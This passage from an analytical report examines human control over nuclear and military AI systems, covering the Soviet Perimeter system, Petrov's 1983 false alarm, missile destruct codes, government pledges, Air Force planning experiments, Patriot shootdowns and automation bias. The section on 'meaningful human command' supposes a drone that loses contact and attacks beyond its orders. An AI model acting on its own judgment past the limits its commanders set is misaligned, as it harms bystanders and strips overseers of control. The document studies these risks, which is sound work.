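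A doomsday machine deters only an enemy who knows about it. A government that built one would have to announce that it could no longer stop its own weapons and convince its rivals that this was true.

### Perimeter, the Soviet dead hand

The nearest real system to Kahn's machine is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union put into service in 1985. Two accounts describe it in detail. Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear command systems, wrote about it in *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation* (2003). The journalist David Hoffman drew on interviews with Yarynich and other veterans for *The Dead Hand* (2009). In outline, they describe this sequence:

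1. In a crisis, the Soviet leadership or the General Staff, the top military headquarters, activates the system. In peacetime it can't start a launch.
2. The system checks whether it can still communicate with the General Staff. If it can, the decision stays there.
3. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory by measuring ground tremors, radiation and air pressure.
4. If the leaders have activated the system, contact is lost and the sensors indicate explosions, authority passes to a small duty crew in a deeply buried bunker.
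5. If the crew decides to go ahead, it launches command rockets. These fly over the country and broadcast launch orders by radio to the missiles that have survived.

The Soviet Union tested the last step in November 1984, when a command rocket fired from Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia, transmitted an order that launched a missile in Kazakhstan.

Accounts differ on the fourth step. Yarynich and Hoffman both say that people make the final decision, and Hoffman reports that the Soviet leadership considered and rejected a fully automatic version. But Varfolomei Korobushin, a former senior officer of the Soviet missile forces, told American interviewers in the early 1990s about a system that sensors could trigger automatically. Many popular accounts also describe Perimeter as fully automatic. Yarynich's account deserves more weight because he knew the system at first hand and described in detail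 how it worked. However, no outsider has inspected the system, and Russia could have changed it since. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said it was still in service.

The crew might not have launched. Hoffman quotes a veteran who imagined a young officer in the bunker, with the ground shaking and every communication line dead, and thought he might well refuse because half the world would already be gone. A government that wanted certain retaliation would see that officer as a defect, but if Yarynich and Hoffman are right, the Soviet leadership kept him in the system.

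The Soviet government also kept Perimeter secret, which makes little sense for a doomsday machine. Yarynich thought it had a different benefit. A leader who receives warning of an attack has only minutes to choose between launching at once and risking the loss of the means to retaliate. With Perimeter switched on, the leader could wait to see whether the warning was real, knowing that retaliation would still be possible even if the commanders were killed. The argument is plausible, but it depends on a frightened leader trusting the system enough to wait.

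Perimeter therefore doesn't block orders to stop. The leadership can leave it switched off, and the General Staff keeps the decision as long as it is in contact. It is a kind of lost-link design in which the decision passes to other people, not to software, when contact is lost.

The system can register commanders as dead when they are still alive. The conditions for a launch aren't independent, so multiplying their small probabilities can understate the risk of an error. During a crisis, a single nuclear accident near Moscow could set off the sensors and cut the link to the General Staff at the same moment. The crew would then have permission to launch and nobody to ask, and its judgment would be the only remaining safeguard.

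Some Americans have wanted something similar. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that faster enemy missiles would leave a president too little time to respond, and that the United States should develop an AI-based system with responses chosen in advance. Within weeks, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and one of the department's strongest advocates of AI, said publicly that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would hesitate to use it.

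### The alarm of September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow. The computer reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and ground radar had detected nothing. He reported a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellite's sensors had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

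No one can know whether Petrov saved the world, as people often say he did. He couldn't launch anything himself, and the officers above him might also have doubted the warning. But they would have had only minutes to decide, and his report gave them no reason to act. Petrov declined to pass on a computer's conclusion rather than using an off switch. He could do so because he had information from outside the computer and enough time to think about it.

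### Missiles without a destruct command

Strategic Air Command kept destruct equipment off its operational missiles because it feared that the Soviets might blow them all up in mid-flight, according to Schlosser, as quoted by Amida. General Thomas Power, who led the command from 1957 to 1964, objected to any recall or self-destruct mechanism because, he said, agents who knew about it could "dud" the weapon.

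Power's fear was reasonable. *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* (Futter, 2016) reported that American officials were considering cyberattacks to disable enemy missiles and command systems before launch. A country looking for a way to switch off its enemies' missiles has to assume its enemies are doing the same. Its own security may also be poor. Borja (2020) cites a government review that found weak password management and unencrypted communications in American weapon systems. The reviewers confirmed that they had looked at nuclear systems.

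So one armed force decided that an off switch was too dangerous to have, for the same reason that some writers on AI risk give. This is evidence for their view, but it is limited because a ballistic missile makes no decisions after launch. It can't disobey a halt order, because it has no way of receiving one. It is also beyond control for only about half an hour, after a long series of human checks. According to War on the Rocks, American safeguards concentrate on preventing unauthorised use before the president gives an order.

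Strategic Air Command refused to give its missiles a switch the Soviets might use, but it accepted the risk that an enemy could stop its bombers. According to the National Security Archive, at the height of the Cold War it kept some nuclear-armed B-52s in the air at all times so that they could head for their targets if war broke out. Under a procedure known as fail-safe, later called positive control, a bomber flew to a set point outside enemy territory and turned back unless it received a coded order to continue. An enemy who jammed that order could have made the bombers turn back.

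Time and numbers probably explain the difference. Crews in the air for hours had several chances to receive the order, and jamming every bomber over thousands of miles would have been difficult, but one stolen destruct code might have disabled hundreds of missiles within minutes. This suggests that the decision depended on how easily an enemy could use a particular switch rather than on a general dislike of being able to stop an attack.

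### Frankel's proposal

Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, began his 1990 case for a secure destruct system by citing the 1971 Accidents Agreement. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised that, after an accidental or unauthorised launch, they would immediately make every effort to render the weapon harmless or destroy it. Neither country could easily keep that promise once a missile was in the air. Frankel searched archives and questioned former officials, but found no official American study of the subject.

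He called his system "destructive action links", by analogy with permissive action links. Satellites that already watched for the heat of enemy launches would also detect a country's own launches. A control centre would decide whether the launch was authorised and, if it wasn't, send a destruct code to the missile by satellite. The centre would also tell the target country what had happened.

The radio equipment would have been modest. Frankel allowed for 50 separate codes of 32 bits, each sent six times, which comes to 9,600 bits. Sending them in a total of one minute of transmission, spread over ten minutes of flight, takes 160 bits a second. He calculated that a satellite 42,000 kilometres from the centre of the Earth could do this with about 12 watts.

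The missile would accept only a few attempts at the code, to prevent an enemy from guessing it. There are about 4.3 billion possible 32-bit codes, so an enemy allowed 100 guesses would have about a one in 43 million chance of finding the right one. If 1,000 missiles each had a different code and the enemy could make 100 guesses at each, the chance of destroying even one would be about one in 43,000.

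Choosing the method of destruction was harder. The cheapest was to disarm the warhead by radio, but the target country would still see a missile coming and might retaliate. Even a conventional explosion could be a trick that left the warhead still flying. Frankel's most convincing method was to detonate the warhead at a very low yield far above the Earth, so that the other side's satellites could detect the X-rays and confirm that it had been destroyed. A cruise missile could simply turn towards an empty stretch of ocean.

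Espionage was the main danger, because a spy who stole the codes wouldn't need to guess them. Frankel proposed storing them in groups at separate sites, or splitting each code so that no single site held all of it. He accepted that this couldn't reduce the risk to zero, although McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, had told him that a president would want to hear there was no risk.

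His answer was a second code, the disable code, which would permanently switch off the missile's destruct receiver. The receiver would stay on in peacetime or a crisis. Once a president had irreversibly decided to attack, the control centre could send the disable code, making a stolen destruct code useless. The missile would end up with no off switch, as Power wanted, but only after its owner had deliberately given the switch up.

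This is a good answer to the fear of enemy misuse. It removes most of the reason for refusing to check messages, even for a nuclear deterrent, which was the most likely exception to the 100-to-1 threshold for ignoring them worked out earlier. But the disable code needs protecting. A rogue officer who had it could launch a missile and then prevent anyone from destroying it, so Frankel suggested keeping these codes high in the chain of command. He doesn't fully resolve another difficulty, which is that the disable code has to reach the missiles before or during a nuclear war, when communications are least reliable. If it didn't arrive, the missiles would fly with their receivers on, and a spy's stolen codes would still work.

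### Objections to a recall option

Frankel found retired submarine commanders "implacably opposed" to permissive action links and very uncomfortable with his destruct system, mainly because the system would make weapons more complex and less reliable. When he made them choose, they showed some preference for the destruct system, since it wouldn't stop a captain from firing. They minded less if someone could reverse their action afterwards than if someone could prevent it.

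A recall option might also make presidents more willing to launch. Frankel thought it would make launching on warning safer, because leaders would have about 20 extra minutes to discover a false alarm while the missiles were in flight. He also noted the objection that a president might "play chicken" by launching missiles as a threat, intending to destroy them if the other side gave way, but he considered this unrealistic given the previous forty years.

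Suppose that a president who couldn't recall missiles would launch on one false alarm in ten, and that a president who could destroy them in flight would launch on four in ten. If the destruct system worked 90% of the time, missiles would reach their targets in 4% of false alarms instead of 10%. The system would reduce that figure as long as it worked more than 75% of the time. But this assumes that the other side waits before retaliating. It would see real missiles coming in 40% of false alarms, and if it retaliated before the recall, destroying the missiles would be too late to prevent a war. The case for a destruct system is therefore much stronger for stopping an accidental or rogue launch of one missile than for letting leaders change their minds about hundreds.

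According to a brief note on a military news site (Cole, 2001), former Senator Sam Nunn later revived the idea, proposing that the United States, Russia and other countries install self-destruct devices on their nuclear missiles. He expected them to be cheaper and more effective than missile defences against accidental launches. No government is known to have adopted the idea. Frankel's design shows that an off switch was technically possible despite the fear that an enemy could use it, but a buyer who insists on no risk at all can still reject it.

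### What governments have promised about AI

Several nuclear powers have said that AI will not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Their promises differ in how much of the process they cover.

The Biden administration made the widest American promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy. It said the United States would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". Most such promises concern only starting a nuclear attack. The word "terminate" extends this one to an order to stop firing, though not to recalling missiles already in flight if they have no receiver. A later administration can replace the review without asking Congress.

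France and Britain use similar language. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command, quotes their promise of human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". It also quotes a statement to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which China and the United States affirmed when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru on 16 November 2024. This was the two countries' first such joint statement. It is narrower than the French and British promise because it leaves out the information on which a leader decides. As worded, it would allow a country to let AI run its whole warning system as long as a person gave the order.

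Congress also made it American policy, in the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the validation of communications from command authorities and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human actions. Validation matters because software that wrongly accepted or rejected an order could take control from the president even if it made no decisions about war. But the provision doesn't set a penalty or a technical test.

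The UN resolution, which Mexico proposed, goes furthest. It "demands" human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying such systems will not autonomously initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind states. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), every nuclear-weapon state voted against it or abstained.

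Those votes don't show that any of these governments wants a machine to launch its missiles. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists France among the states that voted against the text in committee, although the resolution quotes France's promise with approval. The United States also voted no. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects that vote with Washington's objection, made about a companion resolution, to anything that might lead to global governance of AI. The most likely explanation is that nuclear powers will promise human control in their own words but don't want other countries to define or check it.

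Governments kept making such statements in 2026. In October an Indian delegate told the UN that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports. In early November Mexico's foreign minister said his country was still pressing for a rule that AI must never decide whether to use weapons of mass destruction, according to La Razón's *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (2026). The resolution put the subject on the provisional agenda of the General Assembly session starting in September 2026. Agreements on the weapons themselves are doing worse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired early in the year, and in May a Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference ended without consensus, as Jiji Press'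 *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes.

AI is already used in the part of nuclear command that the narrower promises don't cover. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of Strategic Command, who said in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it analyse and interpret vast streams of data. Analysing data is very different from launching missiles, but ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) reports a concern about it from Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute. He says that as AI spreads through early warning and reconnaissance, it becomes hard to tell at what point people lose control. Petrov could doubt his computer because the radar operators, working from separate equipment,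 had seen nothing. If one AI system had combined the satellite and radar data into a single assessment before it reached him, he could still have rejected the warning, but he would have had less reason to.

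## What commanders and operators ask for, and whether they can use the control they have

An armed force could give an officer a working halt button but not the time and outside information that let Petrov doubt his computer. Whether people stay in control of military AI therefore depends on what commanders and operators ask for and whether they could use that control if they had it.

### What users ask for

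In May 2026, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, called for a "reality check" on AI in combat, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’* (2026). He can imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but he wants people to be confident that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports. He promised that "there will always be a human in the loop of that delivery of violence", Task & Purpose reported.

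Bradley compared this confidence with that of the first person to throw a stone from a sling, who had to trust that it would hit the intended target. Nobody can call back a stone, so his comparison sets a standard of predictability. A weapon that cannot receive halt orders could meet that standard if it reliably hit what its owner meant it to hit.

Soldiers have asked more directly for a way to stop the weapon. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports on four questionnaires that a US Army weapons laboratory gave to soldiers, most of them American, in 2023 and 2024. Their answers ranged from refusing ever to use an autonomous lethal weapon to letting AI identify and attack targets by itself. But three requirements stood out: the weapon must distinguish targets from everyone else, it must report its status and explain its conclusions,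 and commanders and operators must be able to control it throughout an attack, especially through emergency stops. Soldiers also worried about ordinary equipment problems, such as batteries, weather and network connections.

The numbers soldiers gave are harder to use. In written answers, they wanted at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted no chance of hitting their own side. When asked how confident an AI should be before they acted on its report, they gave answers that averaged 70–80%. If an AI's stated confidence is accurate, one in four of the targets it reports at 75% will be wrong. The question covered several steps of an attack, so a soldier might look more closely at a target reported at 75% confidence without being ready to shoot. But if a designer made that average the threshold for firing, the same soldiers would reject the weapon. Only 22 people answered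 one of the two questionnaires on confidence and ten answered the other, and Mezzacappa and colleagues advise caution about the thresholds.

The Pentagon's civilian leaders talk more about speed. One official told the Associated Press that the aim was to help troops identify targets faster, and so strike them faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January that he would reject AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". He was demanding AI that acts when ordered to, which gives no support to AI that carries on when ordered to stop. In June, President Trump signed a memo in which he pressed the armed forces to adopt AI faster. He also told the Pentagon to adopt systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", according to the Associated Press. So the officials most eager for military AI have also asked, at least on paper, for it to obey orders.

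### What makes officers trust a system

What officers say in public may differ from what they would choose in a war. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used an experiment to get closer to their actual preferences. In October 2023 he asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to imagine the Army using a new AI system in a large war. Each officer read nine descriptions in which nine features varied at random, including the system's accuracy, its autonomy, the number of civilians killed and which other countries had it. The officers rated their trust in the system, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Because the features varied independently, he could estimate how each affected trust.

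Officers' trust averaged 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. That difference is modest, and both averages are on the trusting side of the scale. Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so they didn't simply want as much human involvement as possible. Trust fell by 0.31 when civilian deaths went from the lowest level to the highest, over three times the effect of full autonomy.

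The officers' trust did not depend on whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology. Some said they trusted it less if an adversary had it, since the adversary might also have found a way to counter it. This is only mild evidence against the claim that rivalry will make armed forces give up the ability to halt their systems, because Lushenko asked about trust, and an officer can distrust a weapon and still feel obliged to use it. One officer wrote that he or she would "never fully trust AI" but had to balance that against AI being a big part of the future. The descriptions also didn't vary whether anyone could halt the system, so we can't learn from the ratings how much officers would give up for that ability.

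### Fast plans and slow approval

Users want AI partly for its speed, which conflicts with their wish to approve what it does. The US Air Force has measured this speed in experiments called DASH, in which software teams build planning tools and military staff try them on simulated battles. A larger follow-up in May 2026, called MASH, linked several tools together.

| Experiment | Speed or output | Quality |
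|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 (2025) | Staff with AI tools handled twice as many problems | Three times as many valid solutions, on a first analysis |
| DASH 2 (2025) | AI made ten plans in about 8 seconds; people made three in 16 minutes | Disputed |
| DASH 3 (2025) | AI took under a minute; people took about 19 minutes | The best tool's plans were 97% viable; people's were 48% |
| MASH (2026) | One captain's team did five or six tasks in the time of one | Analysis still under way in the first reports |

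The U.S. Air Force reported that the software in the DASH 2 experiment was as accurate as people were. But Major General Robert Claude, who was part of the team behind the experiment, said that some of the software's plans wouldn't work, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that some plans proposed infrared-guided weapons without regard to the weather. An error like that is hard to catch because the rest of the plan may look right. Claude concluded that a person would have to check the plans "for the foreseeable future".

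The DASH 3 figures come from an official account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. They compare the best of seven teams' tools with typical human performance, which favours the machines. Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the experiment, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the staff under stress and given them problems outside their normal training, with about 20 pages of new material to remember. The company with the best tool had reworked all the data so that its software could read it. None of the tools was ready for real operations, and making plans is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of battle management.

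Checking need not use up all the time the software saves. If a tool makes a plan in one minute and an officer spends five minutes checking it, the total is six minutes instead of 19. Approval becomes a serious obstacle when the enemy leaves less than six minutes to act, or when there are too many plans to check. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would need nearly 17 hours. In practice, the software would have to narrow them to a few before the officer saw any, so it would do most of the choosing.

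Linking tools together makes checking more important. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* describes how the MASH software identified objects, matched weapons or other capabilities to them and then wrote plans. If three linked tools are each right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, the final plan is sound only about 91% of the time. If each is right 90% of the time, it falls to 73%. An officer who sees only the final plan may be unable to tell that the first tool mistook a fuel truck for a missile launcher.

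Other requirements conflict too. Soldiers in the Army study complained that autonomous weapons would adapt poorly to the unexpected, but a weapon that adapts more is harder to predict.

### Command in place of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, think armed forces can ease these conflicts by changing what they ask of the human. They take the usual standard, "meaningful human control", to mean that a person directly oversees a machine and can intervene. This requires a communications link that an enemy can cut, and it holds the machine to a human pace. Armies already rely on subordinates whom nobody can watch all the time. Under mission command, a commander explains an operation's purpose, limits and intended result, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues would treat capable machines in much the same way and call the standard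 "meaningful human command".

Kate Devitt had earlier used the term for a narrower approach, which relies on instructions written in advance for situations that might arise, like patients' directives about their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues leave the machine more room for initiative, though they accept that mission command doesn't transfer completely to machines. It depends on mutual trust, and although a commander can have confidence in a machine, the two can't share experiences and beliefs.

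They illustrate the idea with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a concealed route and orders the vehicle to send a recommendation if changing route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle tries to consult the commander, detects that its message hasn't arrived, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

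Most people would want the vehicle to do this, since the soldier might otherwise die beside a fallen tree. But the vehicle was free to act because it had lost contact, and jamming could free a weapon in the same way. A drone might have orders to attack one building and to ask before attacking any other. If it lost contact, saw the enemy moving next door and reasoned that its commander wanted the enemy dead, it might attack without asking, and later approval couldn't undo the harm to the people there.

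Wood's argument for limits set before launch has a similar aim, but his limits stay fixed, whereas this vehicle may relax one of its limits to serve the commander's purpose. That makes human command a riskier standard for weapons than fixed limits. Commanders could reduce the risk by stating which limits the machine may relax and what it should do if nobody answers. A complete order would be "Ask me before adding more than 5%, and use your judgment if you can't reach me." The order in the story omits the second instruction, so the machine decides for itself what to do when it can't reach the commander.

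Under human command, people can keep the off switch. Hepworth and colleagues say the commander keeps ultimate authority. An officer who delegates a task to a lieutenant can still call it off. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, by the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, asks whether control is meaningful when someone supervising a fleet of drones can't intervene in real time. A supporter of human command could answer, as Wood does, that the supervisor exercised control beforehand, but this answer is again weak when something unforeseen happens.

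### Whether a weapon should refuse an unlawful order

A lieutenant under mission command also has a duty to refuse a plainly criminal order, and some researchers want machines to have a similar duty. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each proposed attack against the laws of war and the mission's rules and block any that broke them. Australian researchers later proposed a more modest version, called minimally-just autonomy. It sets a minimum ethical standard by having weapons learn to avoid protected objects and people who signal surrender, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum.

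*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) points out that replacing soldiers with machines also removes people who might refuse orders. Someone who wants to seize power by force has usually needed many soldiers to cooperate, any of whom might refuse to fire on a crowd. An army of perfectly obedient machines would need only one person's orders. A buyer who wants weapons that always obey should therefore ask whose orders they would follow during a coup.

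The main practical objection to letting software refuse unlawful orders is that such orders are rare, so even with careful software, most of the refused orders would be lawful. Suppose that one order to attack in 1,000 is unlawful, and that the software refuses 90% of unlawful orders and 2% of lawful ones. Out of 1,000 orders, it would wrongly refuse about 20 and rightly refuse an average of 0.9. That is about 22 mistaken refusals for each correct one, and some of them could lead to the deaths of soldiers waiting for help. An enemy who knew the software's rules could cause more mistaken refusals by painting hospital markings on its trucks.

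The drone may also lack facts that could determine whether an attack is lawful, such as the target's value to the enemy, which headquarters may know. But its sensors may sometimes show something the commander doesn't know, for example that children have just run into the yard. This suggests a limited kind of refusal, in which the weapon holds its fire, reports why, and attacks only if a second officer confirms the order. On the figures above, this would delay about 21 in 1,000 orders. It works badly when seconds matter or the link is down. It wouldn't stop two officers who had agreed to commit a crime, but it would leave a record and prevent one officer from acting alone.

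None of this needs a machine that refuses to stop, because designers can exempt halt orders from its judgment.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot air-defence system followed its operators' commands during the 2003 invasion of Iraq but still killed three allied airmen. On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, so its operators thought they were under attack. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

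The crew could have held their fire, and in 2004 the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry explained why they didn't. The computer's criteria for recognising such missiles covered weapons from around the world and were too broad for Iraq. The equipment that identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The battery had no direct link to its battalion headquarters, which might have known more about what was in the air. The crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats and taught them too little about spotting false alarms.

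On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how the computer displayed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Crews were by then keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution, which stopped the system from firing. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready" so that the unit would be prepared to fire. But the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready, which the officer had not expected.

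In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense for the attack its designers had planned for, with many missiles arriving at once. But in Iraq there were about 41,000 allied flights and only nine enemy ballistic missiles. Even if the computer mistook just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so an operator who trusted every warning would be wrong about nearly a third of them.

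The Patriot is a strong example of people who had the authority and the means to prevent an attack but lacked the time, information or training to see that they should, rather than of a machine that resists control.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. All their volunteers had reliable instruments, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the people using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for people without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, people followed it about 65% of the time,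 although their instruments contradicted it. The volunteers were students in a laboratory, so the percentages may not apply to officers.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias in a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made a first guess, and some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI before giving a final answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew the most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course might do harm by turning their distrust of AI into over-reliance on it.

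Lushenko thinks his survey contradicts the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically. The survey does show that senior officers distinguish carefully between systems when they have time to read about them. But as he acknowledges, it didn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis, which is when officers are most likely to accept what is on the screen. Officers can also intervene so often that the system becomes useless.

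An article in *The Cove* describes an Australian commander who receives a strike recommendation, built on an ally's software, at 2:47 in the morning. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The article also cites reports that Israeli personnel approved Lavender's recommendations after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military disputes the reporting and says its systems assist human analysts. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

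Better software doesn't automatically solve this, because people check less when a tool is usually right. Suppose a planning tool is wrong 30% of the time, and officers who have learned to distrust it catch nine errors in ten. Three bad plans in 100 get through. If an improved tool is wrong only 3% of the time, but officers have relaxed and catch one error in ten, 2.7 bad plans in 100 get through, almost as many as before. The catch rates are invented to illustrate the problem. A military that wants the full benefit of better software has to keep its officers checking.

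Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, suggests that people who call for a human in the loop probably have someone like Petrov in mind. Petrov was unusual, and an armed force can't count on having someone like him on duty. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that the phrase "human in the loop" creates a false sense of security and that human intervention can itself be dangerous. During catapult launches from aircraft carriers, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle better than they can, and manual correction makes a crash more likely.

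### When a system costs too much to switch off

An officer may notice that something is wrong and still not shut the system down, because the unit can no longer work without it. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used AI to help direct artillery. Telegraph India's *Trump administration pushes to unleash the power of artificial intelligence* reports that, according to a case study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the corps matched the efficiency of the best unit in recent American history with 2,000 fewer service members. If the software fails, the corps doesn't have those 2,000 people to take over.

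A simple model shows how staff cuts change the decision. Suppose a targeting system is worth 10 on a normal day and does 30 worth of harm on a day when it has a hidden fault. If *p* is the chance of a fault, leaving it on is worth:

10(1 − *p*) − 30*p* = 10 − 40*p*

If the commander switches it off, the staff can do a fraction *r* of the work by hand, which is worth 10*r*. Switching off is the better choice when:

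10*r* > 10 − 40*p*, or *p* > (1 − *r*)/4

A headquarters that can still do half the work by hand should switch the system off once it thinks a fault is more than 12.5% likely. One that can do only 1% of the work by hand should wait until the chance is almost 25%. Cutting staff from the first level to the second therefore nearly doubles how likely a fault must seem before the commander should switch the system off, even though the switch works as well as before and the software does not resist shutdown.

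The fraction *r* can fall without anyone deciding to reduce it. People who no longer plan by hand get slower at it, new staff may never learn, and other units come to depend on the results. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told Congress that during the Iran war, AI tools converted top-secret intelligence to a lower classification within seconds so that drone operators could see it. Switching those tools off would make the operators wait for information they now expect at once.

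Armies also depend on radios and satellite navigation, but dependence on targeting software poses a greater risk to a commander's control. A faulty radio usually just goes quiet, whereas faulty targeting software can go on producing plausible targets, so the commander most needs to stop it when its output still looks useful. This is a form of the gradual loss of control that Fujimoto and Benz describe, and it can happen even in an army that sincerely wants to keep every system under human control.

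Modular software could make stopping a tool less disruptive. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Air Force owns the program that connects different companies' tools in its experiments, and that several competing tools can run on it. An officer who distrusted one tool could then replace it with a competitor's and keep the rest running. This would help less if both companies had trained their tools on the same bad data.

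### Training, displays and slower modes

Kahn thinks armed forces may be better placed than companies to manage automation bias, because they can test their systems at length and have unusual control over how people train and work. Some evidence suggests that such efforts can succeed. In a second study, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that volunteers made fewer errors of both kinds when told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The benefit depended on what people were accountable for, so a headquarters that judges its officers by the number of targets they approve in an hour can't expect the same result.

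Horowitz and Kahn's finding that overreliance levels off among the most knowledgeable also supports longer training. But Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who reviewed decades of research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), found automation bias in experts as well as beginners and concluded that training or instructions alone could not prevent it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for many years, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that supervising an automatic weapon takes more skill than operating a manual one. He criticises the Army for assuming that automation reduces the need for training.

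Displays can help people check the right things. The infrared-guidance error in DASH 2 would have been easier to see if the plan had listed the weather it assumed. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025) recommends that commanders know what conditions a system was built and tested for, so that they can tell when they are operating outside those conditions. Soldiers in the Army study likewise asked for records of past successes and failures, and for test results from people with no stake in the product.

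The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot's operators to have more involvement and control. The Navy already allowed for this in Aegis, the air-defence system on its cruisers and destroyers. A ship's captain can choose among modes from manual to fully automatic and can set rules beforehand for what the system may attack. The captain can require human approval in a crowded shipping lane and let the system fire at once during a missile attack. Requiring approval protects against the computer's mistakes, but not against human error. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The Navy's investigation found that the system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, while frightened crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

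*The Cove* proposes several checks for decisions made in seconds, including a second officer's approval for riskier strikes and a script of five questions for the legal officer. The first question is whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. The proposals are sensible but untested. Five questions in 30 seconds allow six seconds each, so the staff would need the independent evidence ready before the recommendation arrived. If they didn't have it, the most useful rule might be not to strike.

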